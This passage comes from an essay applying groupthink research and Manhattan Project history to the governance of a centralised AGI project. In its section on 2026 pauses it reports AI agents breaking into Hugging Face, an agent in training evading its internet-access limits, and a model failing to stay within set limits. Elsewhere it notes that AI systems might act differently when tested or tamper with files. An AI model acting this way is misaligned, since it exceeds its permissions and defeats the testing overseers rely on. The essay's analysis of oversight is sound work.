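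These statements are weaker evidence than they might seem, because Trump and Clayton were describing national policy, whereas Janis's condition concerns a leader who favours a particular option in a particular decision. Someone who wants America to lead could still refuse to train a system that seemed likely to escape its makers' control. The Super Intelligence Force does not build AI, and someone other than Clayton or Trump, whose term ends in January 2029, might run a future project. Staff would know the president's general preference for America to lead, and it would matter most when test results were ambiguous, as in Aschenbrenner's imagined choice about a delay.

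The force's report, due in February 2027, offers a small test for directive leadership. Its charter calls for a review of the risks of AI and of how the government learns about incidents, and for recommendations on how to respond. Before that work began, Clayton had already stated his view on being first. If the report compares faster and slower development and gives reasons for rejecting the slower course, his statement did not keep the force from considering the alternative. If it never mentions a slower course, that would look like directive leadership, although a report that a president commissions to support his policy may leave out alternatives for simpler reasons.

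### One leader, several, or a council

The heads of today's AI companies are not impartial either. A chief executive who has raised billions of dollars to build AGI has made a preference clear to the company's safety staff. Dario Amodei has also stated a preference by calling for slower gains in capability. Employees at Anthropic who think a pause is pointless may now find that harder to say, although slowing down unnecessarily would probably cost the company money and leave the rest of the world unharmed.

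AI companies already have directive leaders, and a merger would reduce the number whose preferences count. At present, Amodei can argue for slowing down while other executives continue, and employees who question their company's decision can point to a rival's. In a single national project, the director's view would shape the only decision at the frontier, and the president's view would shape the director's.

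An international project would divide this authority. Under the MAGIC plan for a multinational consortium, or any project with a council of member states, a director could not assume every government wanted the same answer. A delegate whose country feared an accident more than it feared China would have a reason to object and its government's backing. The plan modelled on Intelsat offers less protection because the United States would lead it, and partners who depended on American chips and data centres might learn to anticipate what Washington wanted.

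Divided authority has drawbacks too. Delegates with instructions from home may bargain instead of examining the evidence, and a council could approve a risky training run as part of a deal on something else. The delegates would also still be complying with authority, in this case their own governments. The student experiments cannot show which arrangement would do better, because each put one leader in charge of one small team.

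### Signs that a leader has held back

Saylor Academy summarises a 1996 study by Neck that shows what a change in the leader's behaviour might look like. Executives at the American television network NBC had to choose a successor to Johnny Carson, the longtime host of *The Tonight Show*. The network's president, Bob Wright, said at the outset that he preferred Jay Leno to David Letterman. Nobody challenged him, and Letterman left for a rival network and beat Leno in the ratings. After choosing Leno, the same executives had to decide what to do about Letterman. This time Wright stayed neutral and asked everyone to speak, and experts took part. Neck found that the discussion was thorough and had none of the decision-making defects Janis described.

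The executives may have learned from the first round. The experts' presence could also explain the improvement, since they joined at the same time as Wright changed his behaviour. Whether choosing Leno was a mistake depends on how long a period one considers, because he overtook Letterman in the ratings a few years later and stayed ahead for most of the following decade.

An AGI project could produce better evidence of its director's influence than accounts given afterwards. Before each major decision, every member of the group could write down their judgment and reasons, and someone outside the director's control could hold these statements until the director had written one too. Comparing the statements with the final vote would show how many people changed their minds after learning what the director thought.

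Members could also anonymously write down which option they expected the director to favour. If nearly all of them guessed correctly, the director's silence in the meeting would not have hidden that preference. This would catch anticipatory compliance, which would not appear in the minutes. It would not show that the group had decided badly, since everyone might expect the director to favour the option that the evidence supported.

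The most persuasive sign that members were judging for themselves would be a decision that went against the director's known wishes, such as a delay that the group recommended and the director accepted despite some political damage. If the project had seen several ambiguous test results and never recorded such a decision, outsiders would have reason to suspect that its members were voting for the answer the director had already given.

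## Would secrecy cut the decision group off from its critics?

A secret AGI project would meet Janis's condition of insulation from the start, because hiding its results from China would also hide them from nearly everyone else who might object. Researchers have hardly tested the effects of insulation, however. Better evidence comes from experiments on a related problem, in which each member of a group holds a different part of the facts, and from the Manhattan Project, whose scientists argued over grave questions in secret.

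### One study with mixed results

In 1998 Esser found only one laboratory study of insulation, Moorhead and Montanari's business simulation. The more insulated teams considered fewer alternatives and made poorer decisions, as Janis would expect. But they also consulted experts more often and felt more vulnerable, whereas Janis described an illusion of invulnerability. Moorhead and Montanari measured insulation but did not control it, so causation could run the other way. A team that knew it was in trouble may have felt vulnerable, asked for advice and still done badly.

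Later research has added little evidence about insulation. In 2011 Rose called it one of the three well-tested variables, but the only result he cited for it was Moorhead and Montanari's. Park included insulation in his test of the whole model, which confirmed almost none of Janis's predictions. Schafer and Crichlow did not include it among the sources of bad decisions they identified in 1996. Their later work linked a group's structure to its results. However, Fulton (2010), a former diplomat who reviewed their 2010 book on 39 cases, notes that "structure" in the book covers 11 variables and that some of the contributing factors had no significant effect.

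Insulation looks more important in case studies. McCauley thought it was one of the best predictors in Janis's own cases. In *Letterman or Leno*, Neck blamed the NBC executives' first decision partly on their isolation from qualified experts. Schafer and Crichlow, whom Fulton quotes, described the group that decided on the 2003 invasion of Iraq as "unsystematic, warring, biased, and cloistered away". That group was quarrelling, so the push for agreement that Janis described probably doesn't explain all its mistakes, and insulation can do harm without groupthink.

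Neck and Moorhead found no groupthink in the DeLorean jury, although they counted insulation among the conditions for groupthink that it met. Jurors may not discuss a case with outsiders, and they deliberate in private. However, they hear the evidence together in court, so the jury was cut off only from outside opinions. Secrecy might also keep relevant facts from an AGI project's decision group.

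Choi and Kim found that company teams with more outside contact tended to get better results, while activity inside the team had no clear link to results (a correlation of 0.16). But the contacts they measured were mostly ways of getting cooperation and resources, and an outsider who lends a team money or staff isn't necessarily a critic.

Secrecy also removes the prospect of answering for a decision. In 1991 Kroon, 't Hart and van Kreveld told some student groups they would be accountable for their decisions. Esser reports that these groups had more trouble reaching agreement, shared influence more evenly and took fewer risks than groups that answered to nobody. A second experiment found similar effects among men but not among women. The leaders of a secret project would still answer to the president, but he might want the same result.

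### How a group can miss what its members know

Psychologists have learned more about what happens when the facts are split among a group's members. Stasser and Titus (1985), in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, give an example in which three people must choose between options A and B. Seven facts favour A and four favour B, all equally convincing, so anyone who knew all eleven would choose A. But each person knows all four facts for B and only three of the facts for A, one that everyone knows and two that the others have not heard.

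| | Facts for A | Facts for B | Preferred option |
|---|---|---|---|
| First member | 3 | 4 | B |
| Second member | 3 | 4 | B |
| Third member | 3 | 4 | B |
| All three together | 7 | 4 | A |

Everyone in the group favors B before the discussion starts, and no one fears the leader or has doubts to hold back. Researchers call this a hidden profile, a situation in which the better option is apparent only to someone who combines the information that members hold separately.

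Discussion can fail to correct the mistake because it favours facts that everybody already knows. Suppose, for illustration, that each member has a 30 per cent chance of mentioning any fact he knows. A fact that only one member knows then has a 30 per cent chance of coming up. A fact that all three know comes up unless all of them leave it out, so its chance is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66 per cent. On average, the group will hear 2.6 of the four facts for B and 2.5 of the seven for A. Each member learns an average of 1.2 new facts for A, so he then knows 4.2 for A and 4 for B. Stasser and Titus also expected people to remember and argue for the side they already preferred, which would tip the discussion back towards B.

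Stasser and Titus tested the idea by asking 228 students, in groups of four, to choose a student body president from three invented candidates. Candidate A had eight good points and four bad ones, and each of his rivals had four of each. Some groups read complete descriptions. In the others, each student saw all four of A's bad points but only two of his good ones, though each group had all eight between them. About 83 per cent of the fully informed groups chose A, compared with 18 per cent of the others. Some of the partly informed groups were given facts arranged so that members would start out divided between the two weaker candidates, but the disagreement didn't help them find A.

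A 2012 meta-analysis by Lu, Yuan and McLeod, which combined 65 studies covering 3,189 groups, supports the finding. Groups with a hidden profile were eight times less likely to find the best option than groups in which everyone had all the facts. They also mentioned more of the shared information than of the unshared, by two standard deviations. Groups that mentioned more of their unshared information tended to make better decisions.

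Physicians show the same pattern as students choosing student politicians. Larson, Christensen and colleagues (1998), in *Diagnosing groups*, gave teams of three physicians two hypothetical patients to diagnose and split some of the case notes among them. The physicians were more likely to mention the facts they all had, and mentioned them earlier. Winquist and Larson (1998), in *Information pooling*, found that the quality of a group's decision depended only on how much unshared information it discussed.

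Part of the reason may be social approval. According to *The Collective Preference for Shared Information*, people rate each other as more capable when they mention things that everyone knows. Leaders and recognised experts need this approval less and bring up unshared facts more often. In an AGI project, a junior analyst with the only copy of a strange test result would be among those least likely to mention it.

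Sharing every fact might not be enough either. *Process gains in group decision making*, by Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt, estimates that groups would sometimes fail to solve hidden profiles even if nothing went wrong in the discussion. People who have already formed a preference tend to judge new facts by it. So if members of an AGI decision group write down their judgments before the director speaks, they should see all the evidence first, because writing earlier might fix their first impressions in place.

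In these experiments, researchers built the tasks so that the shared facts pointed to the wrong answer, and nobody knows how often real evidence is divided that way. Stasser and Titus describe other ways of splitting the same eleven facts that would leave every member favouring A from the start. Dividing a project's information will do little harm to its decisions if each part supports the same choice as the whole.

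### Splitting the evidence by rule

Compartmentalisation, the rule that staff know only what their own task requires, would deliberately split up a project's evidence. The damage would depend on who held which facts. If a project were deciding whether to keep training a system or stop and investigate it, most of the reasons to continue would be common knowledge: the system does its work well, the last version caused no trouble and a rival is close. The reasons to stop would more often be known to only one team. One team might have an odd reading from the system's inner workings, and another might have found a gap in a log. This is a guess, since no such project exists, but if it is right, the facts would be distributed much as they were in the hidden-profile experiments.

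Specialists in any large organisation, secret or not, know different things. Compartmentalisation also forbids the conversations that might combine their knowledge. For example, an engineer who hasn't been told about an odd instrument reading can't point out that it coincided with a gap in her own log.

The rule might also keep people from getting to know one another, which seems to matter. In *Group composition and decision making*, Gruenfeld, Mannix and Neale had groups of three try to identify the culprit in a fictional crime. When everyone had all the clues, groups of strangers were the most likely to name the right suspect. When the clues were split, groups in which at least two members knew each other did best, because they pooled their clues while strangers merely added up their opinions. This fits poorly with Janis's view that groupthink starts with closeness. A merged project would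 bring together former competitors who might never have worked in the same building.

Compartments could keep information from the decision group even if its members held every clearance. They could not read everything, so they would depend on summaries. A fact gets into a summary only if the person writing it sees why it matters, which may depend on something in another compartment. If Kokotajlo is right that a few dozen people would be checking alignment, even fewer could see across all the compartments.

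### Groves and Oppenheimer

American officials already use the Manhattan Project as a model for AI. Gibbons notes that Energy Secretary Chris Wright called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" in February 2025. In *Five Ways AI Is Not Like the Manhattan Project*, Martin and Halina object that physicists understood the basic science of the bomb before the project began, whereas nobody has a comparable theory of intelligence. This is a good objection to the technological comparison, but the Manhattan Project is still the closest case for studying how secrecy affects criticism.

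General Leslie Groves, who took charge of the Manhattan Project in September 1942, called compartmentalisation "the very heart of security" in his memoir, *Now It Can Be Told*. At its peak the project employed about 130,000 people, most of whom did not know they were helping to build a bomb.

The rule could be dangerous. The physicist Richard Feynman later described how his colleague Emilio Segrè visited Oak Ridge, the Tennessee site where the project separated uranium, and saw workers moving tanks of uranium solution. Segrè realised that they might gather enough in one place to start a chain reaction. The army had told the plant's managers how much uranium a bomb needed, and they knew they would never store that much together. But nobody had told them that water slows neutrons and makes a much smaller amount dangerous. Feynman went to explain, with instructions from Robert Oppenheimer to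 say that Los Alamos could not take responsibility for the plant's safety unless the plant's staff knew how the material behaved. The army officers agreed. Feynman liked telling stories and may have embellished this one, but it shows how a hazard can persist when the people who understand it are kept separate from the people who handle it.

At Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the bomb, the army insulated scientists from the outside world by guarding the site and censoring the mail. Inside, however, Oppenheimer let scientists with the right badge talk freely and attend a weekly colloquium on the laboratory's main problems. Groves disliked this openness but tolerated it.

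### Could a bomb set fire to the air?

In the summer of 1942, before Los Alamos existed, Oppenheimer gathered a few theorists in Berkeley to work out how an atomic bomb might behave. Edward Teller raised the possibility that the explosion would be hot enough to fuse nitrogen nuclei in the air, and that the energy released would heat the surrounding air and might spread the reaction through the whole atmosphere. Hans Bethe soon found reasons to think this would not happen, but Oppenheimer took the possibility seriously enough to travel to Michigan and tell Arthur Compton, who was then in charge of the work.

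A fire spreads only if the burning part produces heat faster than it loses it. Very hot air loses energy because its electrons give off radiation, most of which escapes from the burning region. So for each temperature, the theorists compared the energy that fusion would supply with the energy that radiation would carry away. Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so they assumed a rate about as high as physically possible. Even at that rate, radiation would carry away more energy than fusion supplied.

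Konopinski, Marvin and Teller wrote up the argument in *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs*, a secret report dated August 1946, a year after the first test. They concluded that a self-sustaining reaction was unlikely at any temperature. They also called further work "highly desirable", because the argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis.

Everyone known to have checked, before the Trinity test, whether the bomb could ignite the atmosphere worked inside the Manhattan Project. Few outsiders could have checked, because American physicists had stopped publishing on fission in 1940 and many of the best had joined the project. Others with the skill were in Germany or the Soviet Union. The first prominent public challenge came in 1975, when Horace Dudley raised the danger in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. Bethe replied the next year that the danger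 had never been real. After thirty years of secrecy, Dudley had poor sources to work from, and he had relied partly on a magazine interview with Compton that Bethe said had got the story wrong.

The check was sound, and Teller, who first raised the danger, went on helping to examine it. Nobody treated him as disloyal for asking. But a group of this kind could also be wrong. In 1954 Los Alamos tested a hydrogen bomb, Castle Bravo, at Bikini Atoll and expected a yield of about six megatons. The yield was fifteen, because the designers had assumed that one form of lithium in the fuel would not contribute much. They were some of the best weapons physicists in the world, working in secret on a question with a definite answer, and they all missed the same reaction. The fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat.

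### The Franck Report and the Szilard petition

Scientists who questioned whether and how to use the bomb had much less success. In a report on 11 June 1945, a committee at the project's Chicago laboratory, chaired by the physicist James Franck, advised against a surprise attack on Japan. The committee proposed first showing the bomb to representatives of other countries in a desert or on a barren island. It warned that after a surprise attack there would be an arms race and the United States would lose its moral standing. Franck took the report to Washington but did not get to see the war secretary, Henry Stimson. He left it with an aide, and historians do not know whether Stimson read it.

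Five days later, Oppenheimer, Compton, Enrico Fermi and Ernest Lawrence, the scientific advisers to Stimson's committee on atomic policy, reported that they saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use". They added that they had no special competence in political or military questions.

Leo Szilard, who had helped start the American effort, tried to reach the president directly. In July he and 69 colleagues at Chicago signed a petition asking Harry Truman not to use the bomb unless Japan had first seen detailed terms of surrender and refused them. Szilard sent it through official channels, and it reached Stimson's office on 1 August, while Truman was in Germany. Truman almost certainly did not see it before the bombing of Hiroshima on 6 August. Szilard had also asked Teller to circulate a petition at Los Alamos. Oppenheimer had just advised the government to use the bomb, and by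 Teller's later account he talked Teller out of circulating the petition, saying that scientists should not use their prestige to make political statements.

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist who had joined the Manhattan Project because he feared a German bomb, left Los Alamos in late 1944 when he learned that Germany was not close to building one. He agreed not to tell his colleagues why he was leaving. In the laboratory's open discussions, they therefore never had to answer the one scientist who had decided that the work should stop.

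Martin and Halina conclude that technical specialists often have little influence over how others use what they build. Secrecy was only part of the reason the dissenting scientists had little influence in this case. Stimson's committee had briefly discussed a demonstration of the bomb over lunch on 31 May, and its scientific advisers considered one again in June, so the idea reached people with influence even if Franck's report did not. They rejected it, and historians still argue about whether they were right. But secrecy did keep the dissenters from appealing to Congress or the newspapers, which is what people usually do when their superiors turn them down.

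### Which kind of question is alignment?

The physicists could settle the ignition question among themselves because they accepted the same laws of physics, and anyone who doubted the answer could redo the calculation. Stasser and Titus call a task "intellective" when an accepted method leads to one correct answer, and "judgmental" when no such method exists. Deciding whether to use the bomb on a city was a judgmental task, the kind on which they expected groups to go wrong when the facts were split among their members.

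Whether a system is aligned seems to be the same kind of question as whether the atmosphere would ignite, because the answer does not depend on anyone's politics. But nobody has an accepted method for finding that answer. The physicists could assume the worst possible rate of fusion and show that the air still would not burn. No alignment researcher can yet assume the worst about a system's goals and show that it would still be harmless, except perhaps by restricting what it can do. An AI system, unlike nitrogen, might also behave differently when tested. A decision group would therefore have to weigh ambiguous evidence, much as a jury does.

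Martin and Halina point out that everyone in the Manhattan Project knew the bomb worked after the first test explosion, whereas researchers do not agree on how they would recognise general intelligence. They would have at least as much trouble telling whether it was safe.

The choice to train a system further also depends on how much risk is acceptable and what would be lost by delaying. Officials would have as much right as researchers to a view on both, and the researchers would be in much the same position as Franck and Szilard. A safety team could convince officials that it had read every test correctly and still be overruled on whether to continue.

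Some parts of the problem can be settled by evidence rather than judgment. Researchers can often establish whether a system tampered with a file or gave two copies of itself contradictory instructions, and a secret project with able staff might answer such questions as well as Los Alamos answered Teller's. How a leader describes the task may also help. In a 1992 experiment by Stasser and Stewart, groups that believed their evidence pointed to one provable answer paid more attention to clues that not everyone had been given, and found the culprit more often, than groups that thought they were making a judgment. A director could tell staff that there is a fact to be found and that the project hasn't finished looking, though this would be harder to say honestly once the evidence had run out and the question was still open.

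### A project with most of the experts inside

Supporters of a single project can reply that it could have critics on staff, because it could employ most of the world's best alignment researchers. Los Alamos had Bethe, Fermi and Teller, and outsiders could not have offered much better advice on physics. A national project with more staff and money than any company might examine its systems more thoroughly than several smaller safety teams working separately.

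This is a strong reply if those researchers can see the evidence. Suppose the project employs 300 of them, and each has a one-in-twenty chance of spotting a particular flaw if shown the relevant results. If all 300 look, someone will almost certainly find it. If only 30 have clearance, the chance falls to about 79 per cent, and if the results are restricted to a compartment of ten people, to about 40 per cent. These illustrative figures assume that the researchers judge independently. People with similar training tend to overlook the same things, as the designers of the 1954 bomb did, so adding reviewers would help less than the figures suggest.

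Hiring nearly everyone would also worsen the shortage of outside critics that concerns Forethought, though hiring on that scale may not be possible. Martin and Halina argue that the wartime concentration of talent happened because refugee physicists had fled Europe and the war had made conscripting experts acceptable. Many AI researchers would probably refuse to work under such a regime. Those who stayed outside would keep their independence but, like Dudley, have to argue about work they had not seen.

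Oppenheimer's arrangement, with a guarded perimeter and open discussion inside it, would solve much of this problem, and it worked well for technical questions. But it also let in spies, including Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who took full part in the laboratory's work and gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the plutonium bomb in 1945. An AGI project's security officers could cite his case if a director proposed showing several hundred researchers all the evidence about a system that China was trying to steal.

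## Would a foreign rival distort the project's judgment?

A national project would keep most of its secrets because of China, and the rivalry could also affect the judgment of people who saw all the evidence. Janis believed that an outside threat pushes a close group towards agreement. Experiments only partly support him, since threat has made some groups decide worse and others better. American history suggests another danger, that a project may race for years against a rival who is not racing.

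### Agreement as a relief from stress

Janis's explanation starts with the discomfort of a hard choice, when the members of a group may fear failure or disgrace, or feel that every option is wrong. This discomfort can drive them to search for a better option if they still hope to find one. If they have lost that hope, they can still take comfort in one another, but anyone who criticises the plan takes that comfort away. Esser summarises the idea as the group lowering the stress of deciding by suppressing critical inquiry.

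This mechanism requires closeness as well as threat, since the approval of strangers is less reassuring. It also implies that people who don't mind arguing should be less prone to it. In 1985 Esser and two colleagues found some support for this. Groups of dominant people, who presumably find disagreement less stressful, reported less anxiety, voiced both agreement and disagreement more often, took longer, and made better decisions than other groups. But dominant people may differ from others in more than their tolerance for argument.

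Some researchers want groupthink theory to give more weight to deadlines, a common source of stress. Choi and Kim conclude from laboratory work that threat, and time pressure in particular, seems to promote the symptoms of groupthink. Their own study cannot show what threat adds, because every team in it had been through a crisis. Esser and Lindoerfer searched the official report on the *Challenger* accident and found 88 statements that bore on groupthink. Over the last 24 hours before launch, statements pointing towards groupthink increasingly outnumbered those pointing away from it. But the investigators knew that the shuttle had been lost. Also, across the historical cases that McCauley and Tetlock compared, threat and deadlines did not predict which groups fell into groupthink.

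### Students threatened with embarrassment

Earlier experimenters had mostly created stress by giving students a story about a crisis, so the students lost nothing if they failed. In *Threat, Cohesion, and Group Effectiveness* (1992), Turner, Pratkanis and colleagues directed the threat at the students themselves.

The task concerned an assembly line for car instrument panels, where work kept piling up in front of an ageing worker called Joe. Groups of three advised the company, and the researchers scored the advice from 1 to 7. Hiring more workers scored 1 because, according to the case notes, none were available. Rotating the workers every hour, so that nothing piled up, scored 7. Groups that consider few alternatives tend to settle on removing Joe, which scored 3. The researchers used this tempting answer in place of a leader's favourite plan.

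The first experiment was the one described earlier, with name tags and the threat of appearing in a training film. The groups without a shared identity spent five minutes listing how their members differed. The average scores were:

| | No threat | Threat |
|---|---|---|
| Shared identity | 3.40 | 2.39 |
| No shared identity | 2.32 | 3.87 |

Threat clearly helped the groups without a shared identity, perhaps because it made them try harder. It seemed to hurt the groups that had one, though that difference was too small to be statistically reliable. Janis had expected loose groups with nothing at stake to do poorly as well, because their members might bargain instead of solving the problem.

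The students' own ratings did not confirm that the name tags had made them feel closer, so the researchers ran a second experiment with 24 groups to check. On two established scales, the students with a shared identity did feel closer.

The last experiment gave all 41 groups a shared identity. Groups under no threat averaged 3.66, and groups under threat averaged 2.17. A third set of groups faced the same threat while music played. The researchers told them the music would probably distract them and harm their performance, and a sign visible to the camera announced the music. These groups averaged 3.68, although a trial with 40 other groups had shown that the music itself made no difference.

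Turner and colleagues concluded that the threatened groups had been protecting their good opinion of themselves. People who expect to fail sometimes undermine their own efforts so they can blame something other than their ability. The students could already blame the music if they failed, which left them free to work on the problem.

These experiments are the best laboratory evidence that threat and closeness together lead to bad decisions, but they offer little support for Janis's explanation of how this happens. In both experiments that scored decisions, threat had no effect on how many facts the students remembered, how many alternatives they listed or how much further information they wanted. In the first, threatened students were, if anything, less annoyed by disagreement. In the last, the threatened groups took about 26 minutes and the unthreatened ones about 20, so threat did not make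 them hurry to agree.

Turner and Pratkanis (2014), in *Preventing Groupthink Risk through Deliberative Discussion*, again found that close groups made poorer decisions under threat. The result would be more convincing if another team had repeated it. A separate study, *Perceived Threat, Cohesion, and Group Problem Solving in Intergroup Conflict*, came closer to a contest with a rival by putting 31 groups of male students through a simulated conflict over values and scarce resources. Groups whose sense of threat rose sharply became worse at solving problems, whether or not they had also grown closer. This is a reason to worry about rivals even if a project's members are not close. However, the comparison relied on how threatened the groups said they felt, and a group may feel more threatened because it is doing badly.

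The students in the 1992 experiments feared embarrassment, while the leaders of an AGI project might fear both embarrassment and defeat by a foreign rival. If they had told the president that alignment was on track, a bad test result would discredit them as well as delay the project. The music gave the students a reason for failure that did not reflect on them. An early and public admission that nobody yet knows how to align such a system could do the same for the project's leaders.

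### Falling back on what is familiar

Staw, Sandelands and Dutton (1981), in *Threat Rigidity Effects in Organizational Behavior*, made a broader claim that does not depend on how close a group's members are. They argued that when something threatens the vital interests of a person, group or organisation, attention narrows to fewer sources of information and control passes to fewer people higher up. Both changes push the group towards the response it has learned best, which may work well if the danger is familiar and badly if it is new.

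In an AGI project, the leaders would have learned to stay ahead by training more capable systems sooner. On this theory, news that China was catching up would make them more likely to do so again. It would also shift the decision from the safety staff, who might have a reason to wait, to the director and the president.

Staw and colleagues based their argument on existing research, not new data. Later researchers have used it widely, but DeBode, Mazzei and colleagues (2025) reviewed this literature in *Old Habits Die Hard* and concluded that much of it had strayed from the theory's assumptions and core arguments. They called for a clearer account of which threats make organisations rigid.

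The threats in these studies vary, and two of them are not much like a race with a foreign state. Amabile and Conti (1999) applied the theory to a company that was cutting jobs. Asija and Ringov, in *How the Threat of Knowledge Loss Drives Firms' R&D Dynamism*, found that firms at risk of losing knowledge could become less able to change their research, though some remained adaptable. The first experiment by Turner and colleagues also fits the theory poorly, because groups without a shared identity did better under threat.

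### The German bomb and the missile gap

In all of these experiments, the researchers chose the threat. The leaders of a real project also have to judge how serious the threat is, and American experts have badly overestimated a rival more than once.

In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter, which Leo Szilard had helped write, warning President Roosevelt that Germany might build an atomic bomb. They had good reason to worry, because chemists in Berlin had discovered fission eight months earlier. But in June 1942, as the Manhattan Project was getting under way, the German leadership decided against a full-scale programme. Its advisers thought a bomb would take too many years to affect the war, and other weapons needed the materials and workers. The Americans had no firm evidence of this until late 1944. Rotblat left the project around then, but hardly anyone followed him. Germany surrendered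 in May 1945, and the first test went ahead in July.

Fear of a "missile gap", a supposed Soviet lead in long-range missiles, began in 1957, when the Soviet Union tested a missile that could reach the United States and then launched *Sputnik*, the first satellite. The Gaither Report, written that November for President Eisenhower, warned that the country would soon be vulnerable. By 1958 the Air Force and the CIA expected several hundred Soviet missiles within about three years, enough to destroy most American bombers on the ground. The United States rushed to build its own missiles, and in 1961 it had about forty. Daniel Ellsberg, who worked on the problem at RAND, a research institute that advised the Air Force, later wrote that the Soviet Union had four that year.

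In Ellsberg's memories, RAND resembled one of Janis's groups in some ways, but its analysts openly challenged one another. They worked long hours on a single problem and believed that they understood the danger better than the generals or the president. Ellsberg and a young colleague did not join the pension plan because they doubted they would live to collect it. But when Ellsberg first offered an opinion, his colleague Herman Kahn told him, "You're absolutely wrong," and Ellsberg was delighted to have found such a place. The analysts argued fiercely about how to respond to the Soviet missiles, but Ellsberg does not describe them arguing about whether the missiles existed. They took the number of missiles from secret estimates, which they trusted because the estimates were secret.

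Groupthink may explain why RAND's analysts did not question the estimates, but not where the estimates came from. Poor intelligence explains much of that. American officials had few photographs of Soviet territory, and Soviet leader Khrushchev boasted that he was turning out missiles "like sausages". Once satellites began returning pictures, the official estimates fell within about a year. A group determined to protect a shared belief would probably have explained the pictures away.

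Institutional interest explains who believed the high estimates of Soviet missiles. The Air Force, which would receive most of the new American missiles, gave the highest estimates. The Army and the Navy, which competed with it for money, gave lower ones and got little attention. John F. Kennedy campaigned on the missile gap in 1960. Interest may also explain why the American build-up continued after the estimates fell sharply, and why the Manhattan Project continued after the German threat had ended, although by 1945 the United States also had a war with Japan to finish.

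People remember these cases because the estimates were wrong, so the cases have the same weakness as Janis's collection of fiascoes. Americans have also underestimated a rival. Many officials expected the Soviet Union to need until the 1950s to build an atomic bomb, but it tested one in August 1949. The record shows that people inside a race can be badly wrong about how close it is, even when they are clever and argue freely, but it does not show that rivals are usually imaginary.

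### A race with China

Chinese companies plainly build advanced AI, so China is not in the position of wartime Germany. It is uncertain whether the Chinese state is making an all-out effort to reach AGI, or would start one if the United States did. In Aschenbrenner's story about a three-month delay, the intelligence reports about China are true by assumption, but a real decision group would have to ask how good its reports were.

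It would also matter who wrote the estimates of China's progress. Clayton already leads both the federal force on AI and the intelligence agencies, and he has said that the risk of not being first is high. The force does not build AI, so the situation does not yet repeat the missile gap. But if a president founded a project to beat China and then relied on his own officials to estimate how close China was, those officials would know which answer justified the project.

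Forethought warns that such a project might also find it politically harder to slow down at the crucial time, even with a longer lead. However, a merger would end the race between Western companies, though Forethought thinks this gain may be smaller than it looks. Teams inside the project might still compete, and regulation could restrain separate companies without merging them.

A merger could also change the race with China. By pooling American computing power, a single project might lengthen the US lead, which would leave more time to pause. But China might respond by merging its own projects, moving faster and trying harder to steal the model weights. Forethought's best guess, held with little confidence, is that centralising would probably intensify the race.

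Foreign rivalry would also put different pressure on a decision group than commercial rivalry does. A company can see much of what its competitors have achieved, because they sell it. A national project would have to guess at the progress of a secret Chinese project, and fear or the wishes of whoever paid for the estimate could sway that guess more easily. Losing to a foreign enemy would also be harder to defend in public than losing customers. Removing rivals at home would therefore make the remaining rival more important and harder to judge.

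### Pauses during a race

Several AI companies slowed down in 2026 while competing hard, which is some evidence about rivalry and doubt. After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI paused for two weeks some of the training that prepared its latest models for release. OpenAI wrote in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it had also held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had paused its riskier kinds of training for several weeks.

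OpenAI announced a broader pause in September, after an agent in training got around the limits on its internet access. Later that month, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) that the company had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, after tests in which the model did not reliably stay within the limits OpenAI had set. Anthropic and Google both announced new models in the last ten days of September, so the delay put OpenAI at a disadvantage.

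These decisions count against any strong claim that rivalry keeps people from voicing doubts. The shelved release is the best evidence, because it followed the company's own tests and not a public disaster. The summer pauses are weaker evidence, because the break-in was already in the news and it took no courage to point it out. The pauses we know of were also short, and outsiders cannot count the doubts that led to no action. A company that shelves a release may still use the system internally, and Kokotajlo worries most about internal use.

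The companies were also free to stop. On 26 September President Trump said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", as the Associated Press reported in *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution* (2026). OpenAI could still decide to hold back its model, whereas the director of a national project would have had to ask Trump for permission to do the same.

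Axios's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reports that the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a regular dialogue with China a day before Trump's remark, after he had met Xi. The two leaders' November agreement on military AI followed. Neither step obliges either country to slow down, and Washington's continued talk of winning suggests that the dialogue has not changed Washington's aims. The dialogue does show, however, that two governments can discuss the danger while competing.

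The dialogue could help a future project judge its rival, because officials could ask their counterparts about an alarming report. But a rival's claims may be false, as Khrushchev's boasts were, and China would have reasons both to understate and to exaggerate its progress. Satellite photographs corrected the missile estimates. Satellites can also find large data centres, but their photographs do not show what the computers inside are training.

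## Would the project be run by a cohesive elite that thinks alike?

Janis thought cohesion was the most important condition for groupthink, but it has since had the poorest record in tests of any of his conditions. The people in charge of an AGI project could still think alike without being close. They would have similar training and the same stake in success, and copies of a few AI systems would do much of their research.

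### Close groups in the laboratory

Making groups closer had no effect in Flowers's experiment or in Fodor and Smith's, and three studies of self-censorship found the opposite of what Janis predicted. Esser reports that in Leana's experiment, members of student teams that had worked together on class projects kept fewer facts to themselves than members of teams that had not. This was the only significant effect of cohesion she found. In Moorhead and Montanari's business simulation, the closer teams reported less self-censorship and came up with more alternatives, although they also discouraged dissent more. Turner and colleagues found less self-censorship in the groups with name tags, which were also surer of their decisions and saw less risk in them. Perhaps people speak more freely among colleagues they know because a foolish remark does them less harm.

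Some results favour Janis. In 1978 Courtright told some groups to limit their discussion, and the cohesive groups among them disagreed least. Callaway and Esser found no effect of cohesion at first. When they sorted their groups again by how close the members said they felt, the moderately close groups made the best decisions. The closest groups tended to make the worst decisions if they lacked an adequate procedure, and they did so with little disagreement and a lot of confidence. This second analysis is weaker evidence than the planned comparison, because a smooth discussion may have made the students feel closer.

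Mullen and colleagues (1994), in *Group Cohesiveness and Quality of Decision-Making*, combined the results of nine laboratory studies and found no overall effect of cohesion on the quality of decisions. Cohesion did worsen decisions in larger groups and in groups with a directive leader. It did more harm when it rested on members liking one another than when it rested on commitment to the task or pride in the group. Nine small studies can't support many such distinctions, but these fit the experiments in which threat and a shared identity did harm in combination.

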